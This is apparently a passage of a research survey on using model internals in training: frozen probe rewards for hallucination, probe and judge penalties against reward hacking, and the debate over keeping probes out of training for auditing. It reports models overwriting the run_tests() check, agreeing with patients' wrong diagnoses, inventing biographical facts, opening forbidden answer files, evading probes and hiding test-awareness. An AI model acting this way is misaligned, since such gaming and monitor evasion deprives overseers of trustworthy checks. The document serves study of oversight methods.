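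Now suppose that the probe reads the model in training. The reward for a given text then depends on the weights too, and the full gradient has a second term:

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇r(y)

The first term changes which texts the model writes. The second changes the score of a text without changing the text.

A small example shows how much the second term can matter. The model chooses between two corrections with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, each with probability 0.5. Let s be the difference between their logits, and let u be an amount by which the weights can raise the probe's reading on every text. With p as the probability of the better correction, the average score is

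0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p + u

Its derivative with respect to s is 0.6 × p(1 − p) = 0.15, while its derivative with respect to u is 1. Training through the probe would therefore push u almost seven times as hard as s, even though only s improves the correction. The policy gradient leaves out the second term, and u has no effect on the probability of either text, so the gradient with respect to u is zero.

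Without that term, the hidden states can still drift for other reasons, and the drift may raise the scores of some texts more than others. RLFR prevents this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text. The same text therefore earns the same reward, regardless of the new model's hidden states. Goodfire, the company behind the work, accepts that naively training a model through a probe teaches it to evade the probe, and presents the frozen copy as one way to avoid this.

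### Testing the argument on harmful answers

The closest thing to a replication is *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same company but covers a different behaviour and different models. Fel, Kowal and colleagues trained two models to stop giving harmful answers, and compared rewards with the differentiated loss from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They calculated the rewards from a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and safe answers. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. An automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how well a probe fitted to the original model still detected harmful answers.

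| Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | AUC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Loss differentiated through refitted probes | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward read on the model in training | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Reward read on a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

On a version of Llama-3-8B whose refusals had been weakened, the original probe's AUC fell to 0.52 with the loss and only to 0.85 with the frozen reward. The two methods use different readouts, but Fel and colleagues also tested a single probe both ways. Its AUC fell to about 0.6 when they differentiated through it and stayed at 0.84 or above when they used it as a reward.

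This supports the derivation. It also suggests that blocking the gradient was the main reason the original probe was preserved, since computing the reward on the live model preserved it just as well as computing it on a frozen copy. Each setting had a single run of 50 updates, so a frozen copy may matter more in longer training. A clear drawback of the rewards was that Mistral refused one in five safe requests.

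### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduces hallucinations by 58%. That figure is for the whole system, in which probes also monitor the trained model's answer as it writes. When the probes flag a claim, the system generates 32 attempts to deal with it. It selects the most common action among the 32, then adds the attempt with the highest probe score for that action to the text before the model continues. The table shows the number of false claims per answer on 999 test prompts, averaged over three runs.

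| | False claims per answer | Share of the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting what the insertions resolve and spoil | 7.4 | 13 points |

A user would get only the 10-point improvement from the trained model alone. This modest improvement in the rest of the answer is a side effect, because the reward covers only the attempts at correction.

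The 35 points come from the text after an insertion such as "actually, let me check that", where the model makes fewer false claims, partly because it no longer builds on the earlier mistake. Much of this effect needs no training. Inserting the untrained model's own attempts at correction cut its false claims by about a quarter, even though most of those attempts failed.

The last 13 points are a net figure, since the insertions resolved 3.1 false claims per answer but spoiled 0.9 correct ones that the monitor had flagged by mistake. Of the false claims that the monitor caught, the model fixed 22%, retracted 36% and left 42% unresolved. Most of the successes were therefore retractions, which warn the reader but don't supply the right fact.

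The fairest baseline is the original model with the same monitor and insertions, which reduces false claims by 31%. Reinforcement learning raises the reduction to about 57%, and choosing among 32 attempts adds roughly another point, so reinforcement learning accounts for a little under half of the total reduction. In a single run, ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions achieved only a 39% reduction with insertions and did not improve the model's unaided writing.

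The monitor's accuracy limits how well the system works. With insertions, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it flagged only 56% of all false claims. Insertions also disrupted the answer in about 3% of cases. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model wrote that it knew of no such case, then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

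### Cost and alternatives

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the grader for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 in search fees, assuming 32,768 attempts per step and $35 per thousand searches. Computing the probe rewards for the same steps cost about $3,800, or 90 times less.

That comparison excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 attempts. At the same price per request, this labeling would cost roughly $58,000. Including it would make the first training run about 6 times cheaper instead of 90 times. Later runs can reuse the labels, so the cost advantage grows with each run.

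A simpler option would be to prompt Gemma to rate its own attempts from 1 to 10. When the untrained model wrote 256 attempts per claim, choosing by probe score resolved 34% of the caught claims, while choosing by Gemma's ratings resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on such ratings made the model hallucinate more. These results are the best evidence that the probes extract information from the model's hidden states that its ratings don't reflect.

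### Fewer false claims or different claims

RLFR reduced false claims with almost no change in the total number of claims, which averaged 63.6 per answer before training and 63.4 after. With insertions, the average fell to about 59, a drop far too small to explain the reduction in false claims.

But the number of claims would not show whether the kind of claim had changed. In RLFR's evaluation, a claim doesn't count as a hallucination if Gemini finds too little information on it. If training replaced some false claims with uncheckable ones, the hallucination rate would fall and the number of claims would stay the same. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that, in other training methods, rewards often favour length, format or brevity over factuality, and that a model can exploit some rewards with filler claims. A blind comparison gives some reassurance about RLFR,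 since Gemini preferred the RLFR-trained model's answer for 508 of 999 prompts, on criteria that included completeness and specificity.

Gemini's role is a weakness because Gemini labelled the data for the probes, which were used to train the model, and then graded the model with the same prompts and tools. If it tends to mark a certain kind of false claim as true, perhaps an invented citation that looks right, the probes will learn the same error. Training will then encourage such claims, and the evaluation will count them as correct. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, and they checked more than 500 examples by hand. Human fact-checkers or a grader from another company would provide a stronger test. Outsiders could start by checking the answers from before and after training that Goodfire has put in a public viewer.

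Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%. Some of the benchmarks were poor checks for lost ability, however. Gemma scored 23% on a set of mathematics problems where Google reports 84%, probably because of differences in prompting or answer extraction. With a score that far below the model's actual ability, a decline in its mathematics could go undetected.

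### Whether the probes still work afterwards

The probes had learned from the original Gemma's hidden states, so training Gemma could have made them useless on the new model. To test this, Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 attempts per claim, then used the probes to choose among them, once on the original model's hidden states and once on the trained model's. The chosen attempts resolved about 55% of the caught claims in both cases. They conclude that the reward probes rank attempts equally well on both models, so a developer can run the system without keeping the original.

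The test has little room to show a loss, because a single attempt by the trained model already resolved 52% of the caught claims. Even a useless ranking might have lowered the result by only a few points. The test is more informative about corrections, since choosing among 32 attempts raised the share of fixed claims from 17% to 23% with either model's hidden states.

A probe can also keep ranking cases well while its scores shift, so a fixed cutoff can stop working, as the toxicity experiments suggested. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an example in models that reinforcement learning had taught to bluff on questions with no derivable answer. A probe fitted to the original model still separated derivable from underivable cases, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 in one group of runs. But its average score for underivable cases had moved to the "derivable" side of the cutoff. The probe therefore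 misclassified underivable cases, and the models had not become honest.

RLFR's monitoring probes provide better evidence of whether probes still work after training, because they use a fixed cutoff of 0.7. Without insertions, they caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. But training never rewarded the model for changing these probes' readings, so it is less surprising that they still work than it would be for the reward probes.

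These results do not show that a probe would keep working if the model had more to gain from evading it. Here, the probes rewarded what the developers wanted, and the model could earn that reward directly by writing better corrections. Penalties for cheating are a harder case, because the task itself rewards the model for cheating. Prasad and colleagues conclude only that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in their setting, and accept that further training could change this.

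### The pressure that remains on the text

A frozen copy prevents the model from earning a reward by changing its hidden states, but the model can still learn to produce texts that the frozen probe misjudges. This happened when Fel and colleagues trained for longer with their frozen harmfulness reward, for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The answers to harmful requests turned into moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases that ran to the length limit, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests. The usual measures didn't show these failures. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, and the original probe still worked, with an AUC of about 0.85.

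RLFR has several defences against this. Legibility and specificity checks reject empty text, overlong attempts lose reward, and a penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference version of itself. The checks are not fully independent of the reward, because the same frozen Gemma performs them and supplies the hidden states for the probes. After 192 steps, Prasad and colleagues replaced the reference version with the current model, so the penalty limits how quickly the model changes more than how much it can eventually change.

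## Penalising internal signs of cheating in reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested penalties for reward hacking in several environments where cheating pays.

### A test that the model can replace

*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 blog post by Wong, Engels and Nanda, introduced a small environment in which a model learns to cheat without being asked to. Qwen3-4B writes Python solutions to LeetCode programming problems. It gets 3 points if its code passes every test and 0.5 points for code in a usable form. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution. If the model defines its own run_tests() in its answer, that function replaces the real one, and the model earns full reward for passing its own tests.

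An answer counts as cheating if it passes only the tests that the model wrote. Before training, Qwen cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every unprotected run, it discovered how to cheat within about 100 training steps, and by the end it cheated on 79% of new problems. It solved another 14% correctly but still replaced the tests. Some of its replacement tests returned immediately, and others printed results without checking them.

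The post compares two ways of using a monitor that flags cheating. A penalty subtracts as much reward as a correct solution receives, while screening leaves flagged answers out of the update. The monitor was either a linear probe, fitted to examples of honest and cheating answers from the same environment, or Claude Haiku 4.5 judging the text. For comparison, some runs used the environment's correct labels instead.

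- With correct labels, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. Both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.
- With the probe, no run ended in cheating under the penalty, and one of three did under screening.
- The judge was right about only half of the answers during training but caught 85 to 95% of cheating. Its penalty gave some protection, while two of three screening runs ended in cheating. Both made the model noticeably worse at solving problems.
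- Inoculation prompting helped in some runs and hardly at all in others. The most protective prompt also did the most damage to problem solving.

Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40 to 60%. Each setting had three runs, so a single run could change the average a lot.

### Ten runs per setting

The follow-up study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), had less encouraging results. It used ten runs per setting, trained for twice as long, and gave the monitors less help. The probe learned from general deception datasets, and the judge, Qwen3 235B, had no description of the loophole. With either penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. In some, the model kept cheating while the monitor flagged less and less of it.

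A probe fitted to cheating answers from three unprotected runs worked much better. When the researchers repeated those three runs with this probe as a penalty, none ended in cheating, and the probe also suppressed cheating in new runs. The December probe probably succeeded because it too was fitted to examples of this particular trick. The drawback is that developers must first let a model learn to cheat.

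Screening could fail even with a perfect monitor. When it used correct labels, which removed every cheating answer, four of ten runs still ended in cheating. Correct solutions that also replaced the tests didn't count as cheating, so they stayed in the training data and earned full reward, and the model kept learning to replace the tests.

### Why a less accurate monitor can work better

In December, the probe classified 80% of answers correctly, and the model trained with its penalty did not cheat. A monitor made by flipping 10% of the correct labels was right 90% of the time, but the model trained with its penalty cheated on 15% of problems. The difference comes from one of three runs and could be due to chance, but there are good reasons to distrust accuracy as a guide to how well a monitor's penalty prevents cheating.

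Accuracy treats missed cheating and false alarms alike, although they affect the model's incentives differently. Suppose a monitor catches a share r of cheating and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and the model can solve a share s of the problems. With a penalty of 3 points, the average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3r
honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

Honest attempts earn more reward on average than cheating if r − f is greater than 1 − s. The table applies this condition to five monitors, using detection rates measured before training and s = 35%, roughly the solution rate when cheating begins. Wong and colleagues give the calculation for the first row, and the other rows are calculated from their figures.

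| Monitor | Cheating caught | Honest answers flagged | Reward for cheating | Reward for honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 10% flipped | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Correct labels, 30% flipped | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| General deception probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Probe fitted to this environment | 92% | 6% | 0.74 | 1.38 |

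With the deception probe, cheating clearly earned more reward from the start, so the penalty could fail even if the model never learned anything about the probe's weaknesses. The formula also suggests that easier problems help because they raise s. When the model could initially solve 49% of the training problems, 60% of unprotected runs ended in cheating, compared with all of them when it could solve 20%.

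In the second row, cheating should have earned a high reward, yet monitors with 30% of labels flipped suppressed it at least as well as the real ones. Wong and colleagues' explanation is that random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. A real monitor tends to repeat its mistakes. If it always misses one kind of cheating, that kind earns 3.5 points every time, and training favours it.

Repeated false alarms may do less harm, because a model can learn to avoid whatever sets them off and still solve the problem honestly. The December post suggests instead that the probe was reacting to early signs of cheating. Few of these signs can have been visible attempts to cheat, since the model made at most ten such attempts per run and the probe misjudged about 10,000 of some 51,000 answers.

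Testing a judge before training may reveal little about how well models trained with it will perform. Qwen3 235B judged 86% of test answers correctly, and another language model, GLM 5.1, judged 85% correctly. But models trained with Qwen as the judge solved 12.7% of problems, barely more than before training, while those trained with GLM solved 19.4%.

A larger penalty suppresses more cheating but risks training collapsing into answers that are simply wrong. This happened in 40% of runs with a penalty proportional to the probe's score and up to twice the reward for a correct solution.

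### Agreeing with patients and inventing facts

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more cheating and used easier training problems. They also replaced the probe's penalty with screening and chose a more capable judge.

In the medical environment, Qwen answers a patient who suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. It gets 1 point for matching a doctor's reference answer, or 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. Training made it more sycophantic, even though correct answers score twice as much. The original probe penalty had no effect. The improved version reduced sycophancy by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and reduced correct answers by about 1 point. The improved judge did about as well.

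The medical probe shows how little accuracy can matter. Changing the threshold lowered its accuracy only from 62% to 61%, but raised the share of sycophantic answers it caught from 18% to 75%. At the new threshold, it also flagged nearly half of the other answers. Screening can tolerate many false alarms because it discards good answers without penalising them.

In the biography environment, the reward counts detail twice as heavily as correctness, and the model learns to invent dates and places. The share of its claims supported by Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%. The improved judge eliminated such answers, reducing their rate by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe detected 68% of hallucinations in the test data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. Correcting the reward worked better than monitoring the model under the flawed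 one, since 49% of claims were supported when detail and correctness had equal weight, compared with 32% when the judge was used.

The ICML 2026 abstract describes these results as a fall in cheating from 70–100% to 0% across runs. The November paper says more cautiously that some interventions brought cheating down to its level before training. This is more accurate because the untrained model was already somewhat sycophantic and the biography probe hardly helped.

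### A direction for taking shortcuts

Fitting a probe to cheating answers requires labelled examples of them. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, instead use 80 pairs of ordinary sentences unrelated to programming. In each pair, one sentence describes gaming a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other describes doing the job properly. The average difference between the two sentences' hidden states gives a "shortcut" direction d. In a coding environment similar to Wong and colleagues', this direction separated cheating from other answers with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated were less useful.

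Their method, Advantage Modification, changes the reward before the trainer computes the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than the other answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets a score s = h · d, and z is the number of standard deviations by which s exceeds the group's average. Wu and Tang write that h comes from the end of the prompt, but it would then be identical for every answer in the group, so they presumably mean the end of the answer. They test two penalties, which apply only when z is positive:

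additive: r′ = r − αz
multiplicative: r′ = r × (1 − ασ(z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z. The trainer then subtracts the group's average from r′ and divides the result by the group's spread.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
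| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The reward values suggest why the multiplicative penalty works better. Successful cheating earns 3.5 points, and an honest attempt that fails earns 0.5. For a cheating answer with z = 1 and α = 2, the additive penalty leaves 1.5 points, which is still more than an honest failure earns, while the multiplicative penalty reduces the reward to −1.6. At α = 1, the multiplicative penalty would leave 0.9 points, also more than an honest failure earns, which is consistent with Phi-4-mini's 84% cheating rate at that setting.

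With α = 2, the multiplicative penalty also makes the reward negative for any correct answer with an above-average score. The harm seems small, because Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems when trained with this penalty and no loophole. A more serious limitation is that the penalty compares answers within a group. If the model cheats in all of them, those with below-average scores keep their full reward, which may partly explain why cheating never disappeared.

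Steering instead removed the same direction from the hidden states while the model wrote its training answers. Wu and Tang suggest that training could adjust the weights to get around this removal, as happened when other researchers deleted a persona from the gradient.

Steering a finished model avoids this problem because its weights are fixed. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) steered a version of GPT-OSS-20B that cheated on 37.5% of 64 coding problems. Steering only when a monitor detected cheating reduced this rate to zero and preserved all 12 honest solutions, but left more problems unanswered. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also recommends steering only above a threshold, as a low-overhead addition to safeguards used during training.

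### Preparing a monitor before the model cheats

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also built their monitor before the model had learned to cheat. Another language model wrote solutions that used an exploit, considered one and rejected it, or never considered one. They trained the monitor on GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states as it processed these texts. When they froze the monitor and used its output as a penalty, cheating stayed near zero for 720 steps in three runs, and the models produced more honest solutions than models trained without the penalty. A plain linear probe fitted to the same texts did about as well, which suggests that relevant examples matter more than the monitor's design. Developers still need to know roughly what kind of cheating to expect.

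Fel and colleagues found that the effect of such a penalty can carry over to another task. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles whose answers were in a file it had been told not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from 15% to 100%. Subtracting a score based on the model's internal representations from the reward nearly eliminated this behaviour, and the models solved 96 to 98% of puzzles honestly. On chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, the penalised models opened the file at most 0.4% of the time, compared with 30% before training. This was a favourable test because the number puzzles were easy to solve honestly, as the answer was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt.

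### When the output is enough

In most of these experiments, a program could have caught the cheating without looking inside the model. Cheating on the LeetCode problems requires writing a function called run_tests, which a text search would find, and the untrained model almost never writes one. Opening a forbidden file leaves a record in the log. Ustaomeroglu and Qu identify cheating answers by applying fixed rules to the final code. Researchers need such visible cheating to measure their results, but the experiments therefore show only that an internal penalty can work, not that it is needed.

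Where no simple rule exists, the alternative to using internal representations is a language model judge that reads the text. The judge clearly beat the probe on biographies and did about as well on medical advice. Wu and Tang's method led to less cheating than using their judge did, by 7 to 9 points, though they asked the judge only a general question about exploiting the evaluator.

Both kinds of monitor were affordable at this scale. Reading hidden states increased computing time from about 12 to 17.5 GPU-hours per run, mostly because the software computed them separately from the answers. Wong's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions* lists $884 for judge calls out of $7,909 spent on the December experiments. In much larger training runs, a probe that reads hidden states the model has already computed should have a bigger cost advantage over a judge.

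Internal signals should be most useful for catching cheating that leaves little trace in the answer. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) argues that reward hacking can be hard to detect from final outputs alone, and proposes monitoring hidden states as the model writes. However, there is little evidence yet about penalising internal signals in such cases. Based on current results, developers should use an output check where one exists, and add a probe when judging the text is too expensive or unreliable and they have examples close to the cheating they expect.

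## Whether internals should be kept out of training so that they can be used for auditing

Developers can use a probe to train a model or to test it, but they may not be able to use the same probe for both. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes three kinds of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Internal states could help with all three, so some researchers want to keep them out of training. Others think this would give up a promising way to make models safer.

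### The last held-out check

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the objection in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves a model's thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect.

In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train a model only on its outputs, not on the techniques they use to study how it produces them. He argued that developers need these techniques to detect misbehavior, and that training on them teaches the model to defeat them. He called breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique".

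A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explained why keeping a signal out of training so that it can be used for auditing matters most for hidden states. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can still check its hidden states. If they also train on the hidden states, they have no deeper signal to check. If the warning signs then disappear, the model may have improved, or its hidden states may have become misleading. Experiments support this worry, since models trained against detectors have sometimes learned to evade them while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

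Training on a probe can make models less deceptive on average but leave the probe useless for auditing, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one in ten training runs produces a deceptive model, and a probe flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If nobody has trained on the probe, a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being deceptive. Now suppose developers train every model until it passes, which makes half of the deceptive models honest and teaches the other half to evade the probe. The chance of deception falls from 10% to 5%, but every model now passes, so developers can't use the probe to find the deceptive models that remain.

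The comparison is somewhat biased against training because it assumes that developers can throw away a model that fails. In practice they would probably change something and try again until a model passed. Retrying also selects for models that evade the probe, though much less strongly than training does.

### All training uses a proxy

Nanda replies that every training target is a proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its written reasoning, and few bother to train on its internals. He sees no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be acceptable and training on internals forbidden. He points out that final answers and written reasoning are both text, and that it wasn't obvious in advance that training on the reasoning would be so much riskier.

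Training on internals may also let developers target goals that are hard to specify through behaviour, such as having the model do the right thing for the right reason and not because it has recognised a test. This is a real advantage, but evasion would be hardest to notice in these cases.

Nanda also questions how useful internals are for auditing, even when they are kept out of training. In February 2026 he knew of no lie detector that he trusted, and he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its model reports experimental. He notes that if training made linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or other tools might still work, though all of them could prove fragile. He is not very concerned about training on internals to make a model write tidier code, but he thinks that using them to train against reward hacking might damage the detection of deception in general.

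The same commenter accepted that these are empirical questions but objected that companies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because they will use a helpful technique unless someone has shown that it hides bad behaviour. On this view, companies would adopt a method that seemed to solve reward hacking even if no trustworthy detector remained to confirm that it had.

Nanda answered that outsiders could easily test whether a method hides bad behaviour. He would also want critics to show that the method fails at its task or that the tools it breaks are important. This requirement favours training on internals, because auditing tools are still at an early stage and may become important only later.

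### One set of tools for training, another for testing

Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, proposes in the company's essay on designing AI that developers use different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. Developers might therefore train with sparse autoencoders and test with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. McGrath calls this and other solutions hypothetical, and says they would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

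The proposal depends on whether a model that evades the first tool also tends to evade the second. In the invented example, 5% of models are deceptive after training, and all of them evade the probe. Suppose a second tool flags 5% of honest models. If it also catches 90% of the deceptive ones, a model that passes has a 0.6% chance of being deceptive, compared with 1.2% when the probe is used only as a test. If it catches only 20%, the chance is 4.2%, which is only slightly below the 5% without a second tool.

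McGrath acknowledges the problem in a footnote. The most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent information, so he is more optimistic about flexible tools such as activation oracles. But Hewitt and Liang's larger probe was so flexible that it could learn almost any labelling, which made its accuracy weak evidence about the model.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review posted on LessWrong in July 2026, endorses a limit it credits to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, under which developers may train on any proxy as long as they keep some validation measures that are uncorrelated with it. Two measures can be correlated because they have the same blind spots, or because training against one makes both less accurate. Detecting the second kind of correlation requires training a model against one measure and checking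 how the other's accuracy changes.

According to the review, probes are safer to train on than written reasoning by this standard. Developers can hold back probes fitted to other layers or other data, and fit new ones after training. But if a model stops writing down a bad plan and still acts on it, no other monitor of the written reasoning will find the plan.

### A reward that cannot rewrite beliefs

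The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward version of this training. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he defends a different version based on the human brain. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular beliefs, much as a training reward might depend on a probe's output.

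He argues that the brain avoids the obvious failure because it stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In his simplified model, desires are a linear function of beliefs. If the vector b represents what someone believes about a plan, the plan's appeal is

appeal = w · b

Prediction errors change b, while rewards change only w. A reward based on reading b can therefore make a plan more or less attractive, but it creates no gradient that changes b to get a reading that earns more reward. Language models don't have this separation, so a reward can change the weights that compute the hidden states a probe reads.

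Byrnes later added that the protection is incomplete. If a system already has one deceptive plan that triggers the probe and another that doesn't, the reward will favour the second. It may also favour a partial version of that plan and lead the system to the full plan step by step. Separating beliefs from desires only stops the reward from creating such a plan directly.

Nobody knows whether a language model can have this structure. A commenter suggested using gradient routing to apply the reward only to weights responsible for desires, but noted that such weights may not exist. The frozen copy in RLFR gives some of the same protection, since training can't change the hidden states that the probes read. But those states come from the original model processing the new model's text, so they can't reveal anything the new model computes but doesn't write.

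### Frozen probes, rewards and honest solutions

Researchers disagree partly because they expect different results from the same experiments. Nanda worries most about refitting a probe during training. After training against a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one that works, but regular refitting puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if refitting works after the model has changed its representations once, it will probably work after the next change too.

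The existing evidence partly supports each side. In experiments from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, only refitted probes reduced harmful answers. But when Fel and colleagues used refitted probes, a probe fitted to the original model became much less accurate. Auditors would fit new probes to the finished model, however, so the old probe's loss of accuracy doesn't show that the model has become unreadable.

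People also disagree about using a probe as a reward. Nanda is less concerned about this than about differentiating through the probe. A participant in the same discussion expected rewards to be worse, because differentiating through a probe would break only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model to avoid triggering probes in general. The original probe remained much more accurate when Fel and colleagues used it as a reward than when they differentiated through it, which favours Nanda's view so far, although their training runs were short.

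Another argument in the discussion was that developers have long trained models in a similar way. A reward model with a linear output is in effect a probe on that model's last hidden state, and using it for training doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability. This is reassuring about probes that read a separate model, as in RLFR, but less relevant to probes on the model being trained, because a reward model reads its own hidden states rather than those of the model being trained.

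How easily the model can find an honest solution may matter more than either choice. The LessWrong review uses this to explain why studies disagree. Models learned to evade probes when the reward required the behaviour that the probes detected. In RLFR, by contrast, a model could earn its reward by stating facts it knew and retracting its other claims.

The review relies heavily on a study by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained four models in an environment that rewarded cheating. Honest solutions became much more likely when the researchers increased both the probe penalty and the penalty for moving away from the original model. When these penalties were strong enough, the honest models passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat. This is encouraging, but developers will most want help from internal signals where honest work is difficult. Wong and colleagues calculate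 that those are also the cases where cheating is most rewarding despite a penalty.

### Whether abstaining keeps the check intact

Probes can stop working even if they are kept out of training. In one experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, reinforcement learning without any probe penalty lowered the AUC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The trained models also became more likely to endorse the form of cheating they had learned. A new probe fitted to examples of that cheating still detected it perfectly. With a probe penalty, the models' representations changed no more than they did in ordinary training, though according to the review this may not hold on tasks where honest solutions are harder to find.

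Auditors who reserve internals for testing may still need fresh examples of the behaviour they are looking for. A probe can fail even if nobody has trained against it, which weakens the case for keeping internals out of training. But this also makes the remaining tools more valuable, and it doesn't justify training against them too.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers train on internals only after all capability training, since later training could bring the bad behaviour back in a harder-to-detect form. They would run their safety evaluations on the model from before it was trained on internals, and trust the final model no more than that earlier one.

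This would keep training from contaminating the evaluations, but it has serious drawbacks. Developers couldn't use internal signals to stop a model from learning to cheat during reinforcement learning, the use that interests many of the researchers in this debate. An unsafe earlier version would also count against the final model, even if the last step had greatly improved it.

### What an audit can find in hidden states

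The reserved check has become more useful since Nanda questioned it in February. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One language model turns a hidden state h into a written explanation z, and a second model R tries to recover h from that text alone. Training makes both better at this:

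loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The training changes these two models but not Claude. The paper's tools recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. The loss does not require the explanations to be true or readable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text. A further penalty helped keep the explanations readable.

In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

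The tool also revealed signs that Claude recognised tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the explanation for any of them indicated awareness of being evaluated. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being evaluated in writing. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure also rose when the researchers steered Claude towards believing it was being tested.

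This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. If developers trained Claude until the explanations no longer mentioned evaluations, they couldn't tell from the explanations whether Claude had stopped recognising tests or the tool had stopped detecting when it did.

The explanations are more useful for raising suspicions about a model than for clearing it. They often contain false details, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check important findings by other methods. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the tool detected less awareness than Claude had openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens covered so little of the response. The 20 to 40% of variance that the tool doesn't recover could also contain something important.

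In the same paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved as it did. Agents with the new tool could identify the cause even without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. This fits McGrath's idea of using more expressive tools for testing. But the new tool's explanations generally agreed with the sparse autoencoders' features, so the two tools may depend on much of the same information. It is still unknown whether both would fail after a model is trained against one of them.

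### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker check

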